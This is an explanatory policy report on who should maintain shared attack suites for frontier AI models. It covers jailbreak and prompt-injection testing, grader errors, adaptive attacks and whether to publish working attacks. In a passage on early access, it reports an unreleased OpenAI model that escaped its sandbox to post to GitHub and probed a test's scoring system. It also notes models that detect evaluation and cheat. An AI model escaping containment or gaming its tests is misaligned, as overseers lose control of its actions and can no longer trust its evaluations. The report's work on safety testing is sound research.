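# Who should maintain shared adversarial testing infrastructure for frontier AI models

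## What an attack suite is and what maintaining one involves

An attack suite is a maintained collection of adversarial tests for AI models, with software to run the tests and a way to score the results. An adversarial test tries to make a model do something its developer has tried to prevent, such as helping with a fraud, giving away private data or obeying instructions that a stranger has hidden in a web page. Developers, governments and outside researchers run these tests on frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at the time) to find flaws before criminals or hostile states do. The people who carry out the attacks, often with help from AI, are called a red team, a term that came to AI from military war games by way of cybersecurity.

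An attack suite needs a maintainer, a body that updates outdated attacks, corrects faulty scoring rules, and keeps working attacks away from people who would use them to do harm. Testers who want to share a suite have to agree on a maintainer, and as of December 2026 they have not agreed on one.

Six US companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord on AI safety on 29 September 2026 (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #83*, 2026). They have since promised to hire an external auditor by 31 December, but the pledge is voluntary and sets no date for the auditors to finish (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, 2026). More than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter asking every frontier company to let independent evaluators work inside it. *The strongest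 AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills in Congress on frontier testing. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies, while the MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts would rely on independent verification organisations.

Most of that argument is about who should do the testing. Less attention has gone to who should maintain the tests, and the lack of an agreed process has already caused disruption. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide two of its models to any foreign person, and the company shut both down for everyone for 18 days. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, argues that the government uses such blunt measures because it has no trusted, standardised way to evaluate a frontier model's security risks. The White House has a framework for reviewing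 frontier models, but it is confidential, and ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) calls for its publication.

### One test from start to finish

Jailbreaks are a class of attack that rewords or disguises a forbidden request so that the model complies. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) breaks a jailbreak test into its parts. The test begins with a goal, written as a plain request that the model should refuse, such as help setting up a fake bank website. The attack changes the wording or form of that request but keeps its aim.

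The next part is the target, which includes the model, the standing instructions that a company puts ahead of the user's message, the amount of randomness in the replies and the limit on their length. If any of these changes, an attack that worked before may fail. Providers also update models without renaming them, so a careful tester records the snapshot, a dated version that the provider promises not to change.

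Testers have different levels of access to the model they are testing. With black-box access, they can only send inputs and read outputs, as a customer does. With white-box access, they can also inspect and compute on the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it up) and internal activity, which lets them search for attacks far more directly. A tester with only black-box access to one model can still develop an attack on another model and check whether it works on the first.

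The harness is the software that sends the altered request to the target, runs any tools the model uses, such as a web browser, and records what happens. The grader then decides whether the attack succeeded. A grader can be a person, a simple rule that looks for certain words, or another AI model. The score is the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that the grader counts as successful. If a tester makes one attempt at each of 200 goals and the grader counts 30 successes, the rate is 15%. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) describes this rate as the standard metric across the literature. Many studies count goals instead of attempts, which makes a big difference when the attacker gets several tries at each goal.

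Software can write attacks, run them and score the results. *What is Red Teaming?*, from the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, describes an early example in which Google DeepMind had one language model write test questions for a second model and used an automated scorer to pick out the harmful replies. The various versions of the method produced about 500,000 questions that drew offensive answers. Finding attacks in bulk is therefore fairly easy, at least for that kind of harm, but knowing which ones are worth keeping is harder.

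### Why it is not an ordinary benchmark

Unlike a set of maths problems, which stays equally hard as long as nobody trains a model on the answers, an attack suite becomes a less reliable measure as developers and attackers react to it. When its maintainer publishes an attack, developers patch their models against it, as they should, and attackers vary it until it works again. A year later, the published version may almost never work on a model that is still about as easy to break as before.

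So a low attack success rate can mean either that the model resists this class of attack or that the developer has blocked these particular examples. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), Amin Karbasi, Cisco's chief AI scientist, raised a similar worry about tests of hacking skill, saying that if every model scores 95%, the companies may be training on the benchmark. This is one executive's remark about tests of capability, not resistance to attack, so it is weak evidence for how quickly attack suites stop being useful. The usual remedy is held-out tests, which the maintainer keeps secret so that developers cannot train their models on them.

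A perfect score on an attack suite does not show that a model is secure, because an intruder needs only one working attack that the suite lacks. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, held a workshop in December 2024 with people from universities, government and industry, and likewise concluded that red teaming can prove that a weakness exists but cannot prove that there are none.

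### The maintainer's five duties

A maintainer has to collect attacks, check that they work and that the scoring is right, update them, control who may use them, and report results.

Researchers publish many attacks for free, but collecting others can take scarce expertise or a lot of money. The Frontier Model Forum reports that Anthropic spent more than 150 hours with biosecurity experts in 2023 to probe a single area of risk. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios about a request to build a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark that would require models to find and exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. Information about one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and Canal would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments.

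Checking starts with the goals. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined the requests used in a large published comparison of jailbreaks, where every request was meant to violate AI companies' usage policies. Of the ten requests about political activities, they judged that complying with one would clearly violate OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline and two were clearly harmless. Yet the comparison had reported its highest success rate against two OpenAI models, over 80%, in this category. Many of those successes may have been answers that the policy allowed.

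Then there is the grader. Chouldechova and colleagues construct a case in which two systems are equally vulnerable, each giving way to half of the attacks, and the grader is right 80% of the time on both. The systems still score 0.46 and 0.60 on average. This happens because the grader makes different kinds of mistake on each. If p is the true success rate, the expected score is

(share of real successes caught × p) + (share of failures wrongly counted × (1 − p)).

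With p at 0.5, the two scores follow if the grader catches 76% of real successes and wrongly counts 16% of failures as successes on the first system, and catches 90% and wrongly counts 30% on the second. These numbers are hypothetical, but the paper cites earlier work in which graders often marked safe replies from one model, Claude 2.1, as harmful and rarely made that mistake on other models. A maintainer therefore has to measure the grader's errors separately for each model under test, which means paying people to re-mark a sample of the replies.

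The maintainer updates the suite continually, adding new classes of attack and retiring those that every developer has blocked. It numbers each version because scores from different versions cannot safely be compared. Some updates are needed because the models' behaviour changes, and a test that a model recognises shows only how it behaves when it knows it is being tested. Lawrence Chan, formerly of the evaluation organisation METR, told Axios that models have begun to cheat more and to learn when they are under evaluation.

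The maintainer has to decide who may read an attack, who may run it without reading it, and when either permission should change. Letting anyone download the whole suite gives attackers a set of ready-made attacks and allows developers to train on the tests. But if almost nobody can see the suite, developers cannot fix the weaknesses it exposes and outsiders cannot judge whether the tests are any good.

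To interpret a reported percentage, a reader needs the version of the suite, the snapshot, the settings, the number of tries at each goal and the grader's error rate. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) likewise holds that whether evaluations are comparable depends on inference settings, scoring criteria and proper logs. But Chouldechova and colleagues found that published studies frequently define their success rates ambiguously and leave the calculation out of the code they release. Nobody can fix such a result later unless the testers logged the experiment in fine detail.

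### Standards, tools and test runs

People in this debate tend to mix up three jobs. The first is setting the standard a model must meet, such as how much resistance to which attacks is enough for release. The second is maintaining the tools, and the third is running the tests on a particular model. In car safety, different bodies can set the injury limit, build the crash dummies and run the crash tests. The second and third jobs overlap in reporting, because whoever runs a test produces the result and the maintainer has to put results from many testers into one format.

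*The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, from the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), proposes keeping the three apart in both structure and funding. Only money from outside the industry would fund the writing of standards, while AI companies would fund shared testing tools. One advantage is that company money would not fund the body that sets the pass mark, which has the most direct power over whether a product ships. However, a company that pays for the tools still has a way to influence the outcome, because the choice of goals and grader can change a score by more than the gap between two models.

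The FRONTIER Act shows how easily the job of maintaining the tests, which falls between setting a standard and assessing developers against it, can be overlooked. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) covers the July version of the bill, which Trahan has since revised. In that version, a developer must reduce catastrophic risk far enough that the model's expected benefits outweigh it, and licensed organisations would assess the largest developers against that standard. The summary does not say who would maintain the tests those organisations would use. Fathom, an advocacy group that backs the bill, considers this openness an advantage because competing verifiers could each improve their own methods without the law prescribing a single one.

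### What sharing saves and what it risks

With that kind of competition, every verifier would pay separately to collect and check much the same attacks. Cisco has already built its own internal benchmark because, it told Axios, it had no better way to measure its new security models.

The scores would also be hard to compare. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which researchers tested two jailbreak methods on the same model and reported success rates of 0.89 and 0.31. The first method made 392 tries at each goal, and a scoring model picked the most promising reply. The second produced one reply, which was graded. A request that works 1% of the time has a 1 − 0.99³⁹² chance, or about 98%, of working at least once in 392 tries. The gap between 0.89 and 0.31 is therefore poor evidence that the first method is better. A shared suite with one rule for counting tries would prevent this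 confusion. In 2023, Anthropic called red teaming "more art than science" and asked for a common baseline.

However, a shared suite is a single point of failure. One theft could give attackers the whole collection and spoil the held-out tests for every tester. If the maintainer runs out of money, or comes under the influence of a company whose models it helps to test, everyone who relies on the suite is affected.

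Relying on a single suite also means that a class of attack its maintainer never thought of goes untested everywhere. CSET points out that the organisers of a red-team exercise choose testers and scenarios based partly on their own guesses about harm. With separate suites, one team may test for something another team missed. The AI Evaluator Forum letter calls for several evaluation organisations inside each company, partly to bring in differing viewpoints, and that benefit shrinks if they all use the same tests.

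Comparable scores depend mostly on a common harness, grader and counting rule, while theft and blind spots mainly threaten the collection of attacks. So it seems possible to share the software and scoring widely and still keep more than one collection of attacks.

### The candidates

Academic and community groups already publish open toolkits, which anyone can inspect, run and correct. Developers know their own models best and have the most money, and they could pay a common body to do the work. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that they pool money in an assessment fund, and CFR suggests that they support shared tools through MLCommons, an AI engineering body. Government institutes are a third possibility. The main candidates are the UK's AI Security Institute, which designs and runs its own evaluations and has published an open-source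 framework for them, and its American counterpart CAISSI, the Commerce Department centre known until recently as CAISI.

Independent auditors could maintain the tests as well as run them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) makes the general case for auditors, arguing that outsiders cannot reliably judge whether developers' safety claims are accurate. Curi reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (2026) that some evaluators have been criticised for their close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in AI risk. The remaining option is to divide the work among several organisations, with one maintaining the public software and another guarding the secret tests, for instance.

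## The case for open academic and community toolkits

A large advantage of having universities and volunteers as maintainers is that outsiders can find their mistakes. Because Chouldechova and colleagues could read the list of supposedly forbidden requests, they could show that some were harmless. Anyone with a copy of an open suite can rerun a test, check the published score and repair the code. No company whose models are under test can quietly drop an embarrassing class of attack. Running the tests can also be cheap. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) report in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* that they could try a dozen jailbreak methods on their full set of 313 requests, and grade the replies, in about 15 minutes for less than a dollar.

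*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, which CAISI published under its old name in January 2025, describes a good example of outsiders improving an open toolkit. CAISI staff spent several days on AgentDojo, an open test suite from ETH Zurich. They fixed bugs and added three kinds of attack it had not covered, in which an attacker gets an AI system to run an untrusted program, hand over files in bulk or send phishing emails. They then released the improved version publicly.

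### How the best-known suites work

HarmBench, JailbreakBench and AgentDojo all date from 2024. Before then, researchers who invented an attack usually also invented their own test for it. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan et al., 2024) reports at least nine different test set-ups in earlier papers, with results that nobody could sensibly compare.

The team wrote 510 forbidden requests, known in the field as behaviours, of which 400 are text only and 110 include an image. The main grader is a small language model they trained for the purpose. It counts any clear attempt to comply as a successful attack, even if the resulting code would not run. The team also found that the permitted length of a reply could change the success rate by up to 30% with the word-matching graders common at the time, so they fixed the length at 512 tokens (words or pieces of words). They ran 18 attack methods on 33 models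 and found that no attack worked well against all the models and no model held up well against all the attacks.

For *JailbreakBench*, Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) used only 100 harmful requests but paired each with a harmless one on the same topic, to catch models that refuse everything. Their main addition was a public store of attack records. Each record holds the prompt, the reply, the grader's verdict and the number of tries, so other researchers can check a claimed success by reading it. To choose a grader, they compared six candidates with the majority view of three experts on 300 replies. GPT-4's verdicts matched the experts' 90.3% of the time, and those of Llama 3 70B, whose weights are public, matched 90.7% of the time. The team chose Llama, partly because OpenAI could change GPT-4 at any time. The default reply length is 150 tokens in JailbreakBench and 512 in HarmBench,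 so the two suites' success rates are not comparable, even though both were meant to standardise the field.

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests agents, which are models that use tools such as an email account to carry out tasks. The attack is prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in something the agent will read. The paper simulates an office workspace, a Slack account, a travel agency and a bank, and pairs every ordinary task in each setting with every attacker's goal. The bank has 16 tasks and 9 goals, which makes 144 tests, and the four settings together make 629. A fixed rule, rather than an AI grader, checks whether the money moved or the email went out, because an injection that hijacks the agent might also hijack an AI grader.

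It is harder to say who is responsible for these suites now. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit whose staff co-wrote HarmBench, hosts its code. JailbreakBench has its own project page, where its founders at four institutions invited anyone to submit attacks and defences. AgentDojo now has several versions. ETH Zurich's research group publishes the original, NIST's *AgentDojo-Inspect* is the US government's copy with the changes described above, and UK AISI's *AgentDojo* is part of that institute's open test collection. The suite has also grown. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) counts more than 900 combinations of task and attack. An AgentDojo score therefore means little unless the tester names the version.

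### Other tools and public exercises

These three are a small part of what is available. A researcher at CSET examined 23 red-teaming resources, of which 18 could run tests on a model directly and 5 only helped testers, for instance by writing prompts. Some, such as garak from the chipmaker Nvidia, come with a fixed set of tests and are easy to run. Others, such as AISI's Inspect, are harnesses that require testers to supply their own tests and code. Many tools use one AI system to attack another, as Microsoft's PyRIT does.

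The survey found gaps in two of the maintainer's duties, checking and updating. More than half of the tools used an AI grader, but the researcher found nothing in their documentation about how reliable the grading was. The researcher also found no tool that explicitly supported human scoring. A tool with fixed tests needs an active developer to add new attacks, and many had none. The survey doesn't say how many, and the researcher found the tools through contacts among red-teamers, so it gives a rough picture of the field.

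Open work can also mean inviting the public to attack AI systems. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes three red-teaming exercises from late 2024. The first, run with NIST, was open to any adult living in the United States, and 457 people enrolled. They tried to make a meal planner give harmful advice, a travel assistant get facts wrong and a film guide reveal spoilers. The organisers picked red-teamers from the 30 highest scorers for the second exercise, an in-person event where two teams attacked office software from four companies. The third, run with a Singapore government agency, tested for cultural bias across nine countries and languages.

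Kennedy and colleagues conclude that such exercises work, that other countries could copy them, and that a broad public knows local norms that a company's own testers don't. The Singapore exercise also produced data for building new tests. However, the paper gives enrolment figures but no success rates, so readers cannot tell whether the public found anything that professionals would have missed. Film spoilers are also very different from the attacks that worry governments.

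### How quickly fixed attacks go stale

CAISI's work on AgentDojo also shows how misleading an old list of attacks can be. The staff tested an agent that ran on the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest attack already in the suite succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI staff and red-teamers from AISI then wrote new attacks for this model, developing them on some of the office tasks and scoring them on others. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, which they weren't designed for. A buyer who saw only the 11% figure would have badly misjudged the model.

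In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), a team that includes researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. The team used adaptive attacks, which the attacker revises in response to the defence, and these succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. On AgentDojo, the attack success rate rose from as little as 1% to above 95% against two defences based on careful instructions to the model, and from 2% to 96% against a specially trained model. On a selected set of cases, automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while participants in a public competition collectively broke every case.

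Those are close to worst-case figures. The team assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power and, when testing filters, let the attack software see the filter's confidence score, which an outsider would rarely have. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a much more limited attacker, which rewrites an injection over a few rounds and learns only whether each version succeeded. One filter, PIGuard, blocked all of AgentDojo's fixed attacks on a GPT-4o mini agent but let through 28% of the adaptive ones. Nasr and colleagues had reached a 71% success rate against the same filter in a different set-up. Some defences held in Ma and colleagues' tests, especially those that restrict what an agent may do instead of trying to recognise an attack.

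*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) likewise reports attack success rates of up to 50% against defences that had looked strongest on fixed tests. That figure comes from 40 cases chosen because they were vulnerable, so it probably overstates the average rate.

Researchers know the limits of fixed attacks but still often use them, partly because adaptive attacks are hard to run well. *RAISED* (October 2026) tried an adaptive attack tool on its defence, but the tool got no signal it could use to improve its attacks. The paper rightly does not count this as evidence that the defence is robust, and it limits its claims to fixed attacks. A shared suite that relied on adaptive attacks would need some way to distinguish a strong defence from an attack that failed to adapt.

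However, decay is a weaker objection to open suites than it appears from these numbers. CAISI, Nasr and colleagues, and Ma and colleagues all ran their new attacks inside AgentDojo. Its original attacks were out of date, but its simulated bank and inbox and its scoring rules were still useful. Debenedetti and colleagues expected this and designed the software so that a researcher can add an attack by writing a single function. But AgentDojo still needs people to write new attacks every few months.

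### Graders that overstate success

An outdated attack makes a model look safer than it is, while a bad grader usually makes it look less safe. Souly and colleagues tested a published claim that just translating forbidden requests into a little-spoken language worked on GPT-4 43% of the time. The replies they got were mostly vacuous or incoherent. The model had not refused, and the original grading had counted that as success.

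Their own grader, StrongREJECT, gives each reply a score from 0 to 1:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

StrongREJECT gives a refusal a score of 0. If the model answers, an AI model rates how specific and how convincing the reply is, each from 0 to 1, and the score is the average of the two. A rambling reply rated 0.1 for each quality gets 0.1 overall, whereas a grader that only looks for refusals would give it full marks. The researchers compared several graders with the ratings of five people on 1,361 replies. On the same scale from 0 to 1, a simple search for refusal phrases overstated success by 0.48 on average, HarmBench's grader by 0.013 and StrongREJECT by 0.012. The researchers also found that many jailbreaks make the model less capable, which helps explain why getting past a refusal so often yields nothing useful.

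A team testing its own grader has an interest in the result, but later work broadly supports this finding. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) found that StrongREJECT did well on both datasets and that HarmBench's grader remained competitive.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports much worse results for AI graders. It compares four graders, including HarmBench's, with 6,642 human labels and finds them on average only slightly better than chance. But the team had people label only replies that a version of StrongREJECT had already marked as harmful. That sample concentrates the doubtful cases and leaves out the many plain refusals that any grader gets right. The result therefore shows that graders are poor at separating real successes from false alarms, not that they are wrong half the time in ordinary use. This weakness matters most for attacks that produce many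 replies and keep the one the grader scores highest. With enough tries, such an attack will find replies that the grader wrongly counts as successes, even if it never gets the model to produce a harmful one.

*Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026) says that a reported success rate can depend more on the grader than on the attack, although its experiments cover only small models.

Openness made these corrections possible. The coin-flip team used HarmBench's requests and StrongREJECT's grader, and could audit them only because both were public. But nobody was responsible for adding the corrections to a common suite. The coin-flip team released two new datasets, the October paper proposes another grading method, and *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) adds another benchmark. Academics get far more credit for creating a new benchmark than for repairing someone else's. This seems a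 more serious weakness than decay, because it leaves the field with better graders but no agreement to use them.

### Whether to publish the attacks

Nasr and colleagues admit that criminals could misuse their attack software but argue that withholding it would be more dangerous, because companies would keep deploying defences that only appear to work. Their results support this, since published tests had missed the weakness of nearly every defence they tried. This is a good argument for publishing methods and scores, but less clearly one for publishing every attack that still works on a product in use.

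Chao and colleagues give three reasons for publishing jailbreaks. The code for most jailbreaks is already public, a search engine can find most of the information that jailbroken models produce, and developers can train their models on the published attacks. Scale Labs, part of the data company Scale AI, similarly judged that its collection of human-written jailbreaks posed "low marginal risk", given what others had already released. But by this reasoning, each release makes the next one easier to justify.

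The argument about search engines also weakens as the tests improve. Mazeika and colleagues wrote some requests that depend on supplied background, so that a search would not answer them. One of the researchers looked up 20 of these on Google and found answers to none, compared with about half for two older sets of requests. The argument fails for prompt injection, because the attacker wants an action, such as a payment, and the working attack is itself the dangerous information.

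Developers benefit from training on the published attacks, but the attacks are then no longer a valid test. HarmBench forbids users to tune their defences on its 410 test requests. Nobody can enforce this rule when the requests are on the internet, and a developer could break it by accident by training on web pages without filtering out the requests.

An experiment by Mazeika and colleagues suggests how far this could distort a score. They trained a model against one class of automated attack, which then succeeded 5.9% of the time, compared with about 30% against the next most resistant model. The training helped less against attacks that worked differently, so a test using only the first class would have overstated the model's safety.

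Held-out tests are the obvious remedy, and they can be stolen from fewer places. But a fully held-out suite gives up the main advantage of open toolkits, because outsiders need the maintainer's invitation to run the kind of audit that exposed harmless requests and unreliable graders.

Gray Swan, an AI security company, has tried a partly open approach. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on the company's public competition, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 frontier models and succeeded 8,648 times. Gray Swan published the test software but withheld nearly all the attacks. Each developer in the partnership received the attacks on its own models and on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. AISI and CAISI received everything, and other researchers can ask Gray Swan to run the full benchmark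 for them.

The public also got 95 attacks that worked on Qwen, Alibaba's open-weight model, but on none of the closed models. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* helps explain this choice. It reports that attacks that beat the more resistant models often worked on weaker ones too, but not the other way round. Publishing an attack that works on the most resistant model therefore puts users of almost every model at risk, while the 95 mainly endanger people who use Qwen. For the same reason, the 95 are nearly useless for testing the best models. Academics outside the partnership can inspect Gray Swan's tools but not the most important evidence, which is the attacks that worked on the closed models.

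Even so, tiered release looks better than either extreme. A maintainer can publish the requests, the harness, the grader and any attacks that have stopped working, and restrict the few that still work on products in use. The maintainer would have to let some outside researchers read the restricted attacks, which Gray Swan's offer to run the benchmark on request does not allow.

### Who does the upkeep

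Academic funding is badly suited to keeping this work going after the paper is out. Chao and colleagues thank, among others, the US Army Research Office, the National Science Foundation, the Sloan Foundation, Google and Amazon. Grants and fellowships like these usually pay for a few years of new research. Students write much of the code, and the people who understand it leave when they graduate. Some go to the companies whose models are being tested. Zifan Wang, who worked on HarmBench at the Center for AI Safety, is listed on the 2026 competition paper as a Meta employee. Community projects can disappear too. A well-known website where volunteers collected jailbreaks was offline by 2024.

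Academics also have trouble getting access to the models that matter most. The coin-flip team left out commercial models, partly because sending them harmful requests often got accounts suspended. Legal protection for researchers might ease this problem. The largest model the team tested had 32 billion parameters, and several of the other 2026 studies used smaller ones. A method that works on such models may also work on frontier models, but someone with access to frontier models has to check.

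Companies can pay for steady upkeep, as Microsoft does for PyRIT and Nvidia does for garak. Neither is neutral, since Microsoft sells access to AI models and Nvidia sells chips to the companies that build them. An owner can move its engineers to other work or neglect a class of attack that embarrasses a customer. Because the code is open, others can copy it and preserve what already exists, but they still need people to maintain the copy.

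The resources needed vary a great deal. CAISI's staff took only days to repair and extend AgentDojo's code, and Souly and colleagues stopped collecting human ratings when they had spent their $2,500 budget. Fresh attacks cost more. Gray Swan's competition offered $40,000 in prizes, or a little under $5 for each successful attack, before staff costs. One round is also not enough. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the company held the competition six times between late 2025 and August 2026, which would be $240,000 in less than a year at the same prize level. A university group could raise that sum once but would struggle to raise it every year. Gray Swan has relied on sponsorship from AISI and from the developers whose models it tests.

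## The case for the developers and a body they fund

The largest AI developers could pay for regular rounds of new attacks out of their ordinary budgets. They also have access that a university cannot buy. Their staff can search for attacks using the model weights, test new models before release, and study logs of how people use and misuse earlier ones. When a developer's red team finds a flaw, colleagues at the same company can fix it, whereas an outside researcher can only report it and wait for the developer to act.

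A case from 2026 shows why seeing a model early can matter. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) describes an unreleased OpenAI model that the company was running in a sandbox, a computing environment cut off from the wider internet. The model had conflicting instructions about where to post the results of an experiment, one of which was to use GitHub, a public site for sharing code. It spent an hour finding weaknesses in the sandbox, got out and posted the results. In another case, it looked for a way into a test's scoring system to see other models' answers. OpenAI paused the model's deployment and built safeguards that monitor a whole task instead of each step.

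Few people outside OpenAI could have seen any of this, because the model was unreleased. But OpenAI's existing evaluations had not covered this kind of behaviour, so the episode is better evidence for the value of early access than for the quality of the company's tests.

### What internal red teams do

For some of its tests, OpenAI (2025) has human red-teamers talk to a particular version of a model until a conversation leads it to break its standing instructions. The company saves that conversation, replays it word for word on other models, and publishes results from this test when it releases a model. It also tries to replace any test on which its models score perfectly, since such a test no longer shows whether they are improving. So an internal red team already collects, updates and guards attacks, though only for one company.

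Some developers also let outsiders check their conclusions. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concludes that there is a very low but not quite negligible risk of Anthropic's models taking harmful actions of their own accord. Anthropic published the report with two reviews, one by its own staff and one by METR. This is a good precedent, although the report is about models that misbehave by themselves and not about how well they resist an attacker.

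An internal red team works close to the people who can fix the flaws it finds, but this is an advantage only if managers let them fix those flaws. The team also has to work to its employer's timetable, and delays cost the employer money. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* cites a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about the security of its models months before a breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The breach led to a lawsuit against OpenAI. According to emails the newspaper saw, executives had called for faster testing, which then went ahead without adequate security checks.

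### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models and published the results. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 through Anthropic's public API, which lets customers' software send requests to a model, and compared them with its own GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Because some safeguards outside the models would have interfered with the tests, both companies relaxed them.

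One group of tests checked whether a model would keep following its standing instructions when a user tried to talk it out of them. In the simplest test, the instructions contained a password and the attacks tried to extract it. Both Claude models and o3 had perfect scores on it. The Claude models also did best in longer conversations where the user kept pushing against a rule. But OpenAI's red-teamers had found those conversations by attacking OpenAI's own models. A conversation chosen because it broke one model often works less well on another, so this result probably overstates Claude's advantage.

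The jailbreak test used 60 forbidden questions from an updated version of StrongREJECT, each in about 20 disguised forms, for roughly 1,200 attempts on each model. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 complied much more often than the other four, which were reasoning models that work through a problem in writing before they answer. Among those four, o3 and o4-mini scored slightly better than the Claude models. OpenAI's staff then read many of the failures and concluded that most of this gap came from the grader, which tended to mark tactful refusals as harmful answers and did so more often with Claude.

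The way OpenAI calculated the score probably magnified those mistakes. It measured resistance only on the most harmful tenth of the attempts:

score = 1 − average harmfulness of the worst 10% of replies

In an invented example, a model gives 20 fully harmful replies in 1,200 attempts and the rest are harmless, but the grader marks 60 of the harmless ones as fully harmful. The grader is wrong on only 5% of the replies, but all 60 mistakes land among the worst 120, so the score drops from 0.83 to 0.33. A maintainer who wants to report worst-case behaviour therefore needs people to check the worst replies by hand, as OpenAI did.

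Reasoning did not always help. In another test, the model played a maths tutor who had to guide a student without revealing the answer, while the student argued for being told. Sonnet 4 with reasoning off did better than Opus 4 with reasoning on. OpenAI considers attacks like this more likely in real life than attacks that use elaborate disguises.

Anthropic's half of the exercise used simulated situations to look for sabotage, self-preservation, flattery and willingness to help with misuse. According to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025), none of the models seemed seriously misaligned and o3 behaved best, but GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to cooperate with a user who wanted to do harm. o4-mini had been among the most resistant models on OpenAI's jailbreak test, so either company's results alone would have given an incomplete picture of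 it. Anthropic also tested some areas, such as whistleblowing, that OpenAI did not treat as priorities.

This is fairly good evidence that rivals can find each other's blind spots, but it comes from a single pilot. The companies tested models already on sale, so neither revealed its unreleased work. OpenAI had launched GPT-5 by the time the results came out. OpenAI also warned that the comparisons were not like for like, partly because each company knew its own models much better, and cautioned against drawing sweeping conclusions from them. It said that more standard testing software would make future rounds easier, and named CAISI and AISI as particularly useful for this. One of the two companies was therefore asking for shared infrastructure and looking to government institutes for help with it.

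### Tools and warnings that the companies share

Later in 2025, Anthropic released Petri, an open-source tool for alignment auditing, which means checking whether a model behaves as its developer intended. Anthropic explains that Petri uses AI agents to create test environments for other models. Because the agents can invent new situations, Petri should go out of date more slowly than a fixed list of attacks. But two testers are less likely to run the same test, and the results may depend on which model acts as the auditor. Petri could be a useful part of a shared suite, but only with fixed versions and settings.

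The companies already have a common organisation, the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. In 2025 its members agreed to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. Attacks that work on one model often work on others, so a developer that hears about an attack early can prepare a defence before criminals discover the attack.

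But a private warning system does only part of a maintainer's job. Members learn that an attack exists, but they may not get a common way to run it, score it or check whether a later fix worked. Auditors and academics outside the group may not hear about it. Money is a smaller obstacle. The Chinese financial news agency Cailian Press, in *谷歌、OpenAI、Anthropic据称拟共建“前沿AI标准局”* (2026), puts the Forum's AI safety fund at more than $10 million. That would pay for 250 rounds of prizes the size of those in Gray Swan's competition, although the fund has other purposes.

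### Hassabis's plan for a standards body

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a much more ambitious joint body in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He wants the United States to set up a standards body modeled on FINRA, the American brokerage industry's self-regulator, which works under federal oversight. AI companies would provide most of the money, because the body would need first-rate engineers and enough computing power for large-scale tests. Independent experts and representatives of open-source developers would sit on the board.

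The body would first choose a set of benchmarks and a threshold on each. Any model that scored above the thresholds would count as a frontier model, and its maker would be expected to share it for review "up to 30 days before release". Review would be voluntary at first. Once the tests had proved effective, the government could require frontier models to pass them before going on sale in the United States. The body would work with federal agencies and the national laboratories on national security tests, and with developers on serious flaws found after release.

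Kahn reports a review period of at least 30 days, but the essay's wording makes 30 days the maximum. A company could hand over its model a week before launch and still comply. That may be enough time to run an existing suite, but it leaves red-teamers little time to write new attacks against the model. In its AgentDojo tests, CAISI found most of the weakness through such attacks. A review meant to include adaptive attacks needs a minimum period.

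The plan handles upkeep better than most. Hassabis suggests updating the tests about every quarter and replacing any that are outdated or too easy. The body would at first develop its tests in consultation with the developers, and later build enough expertise to write its own held-out tests. It would also encourage outside auditors to help. The plan is weakest in the early period, when companies would help write the tests used on their own models. Hassabis sets no date or budget for the switch to the body's own tests.

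The plan also covers attack suites less than its reputation suggests. Most of the tests it describes measure what a model can do, such as in cyberattacks or biology, and whether an agent tries to deceive people or get round its safeguards. Hassabis barely discusses how well the safeguards hold when a person attacks them. A body with good engineers and access to unreleased models could easily test this, but it would need an explicit instruction to do so.

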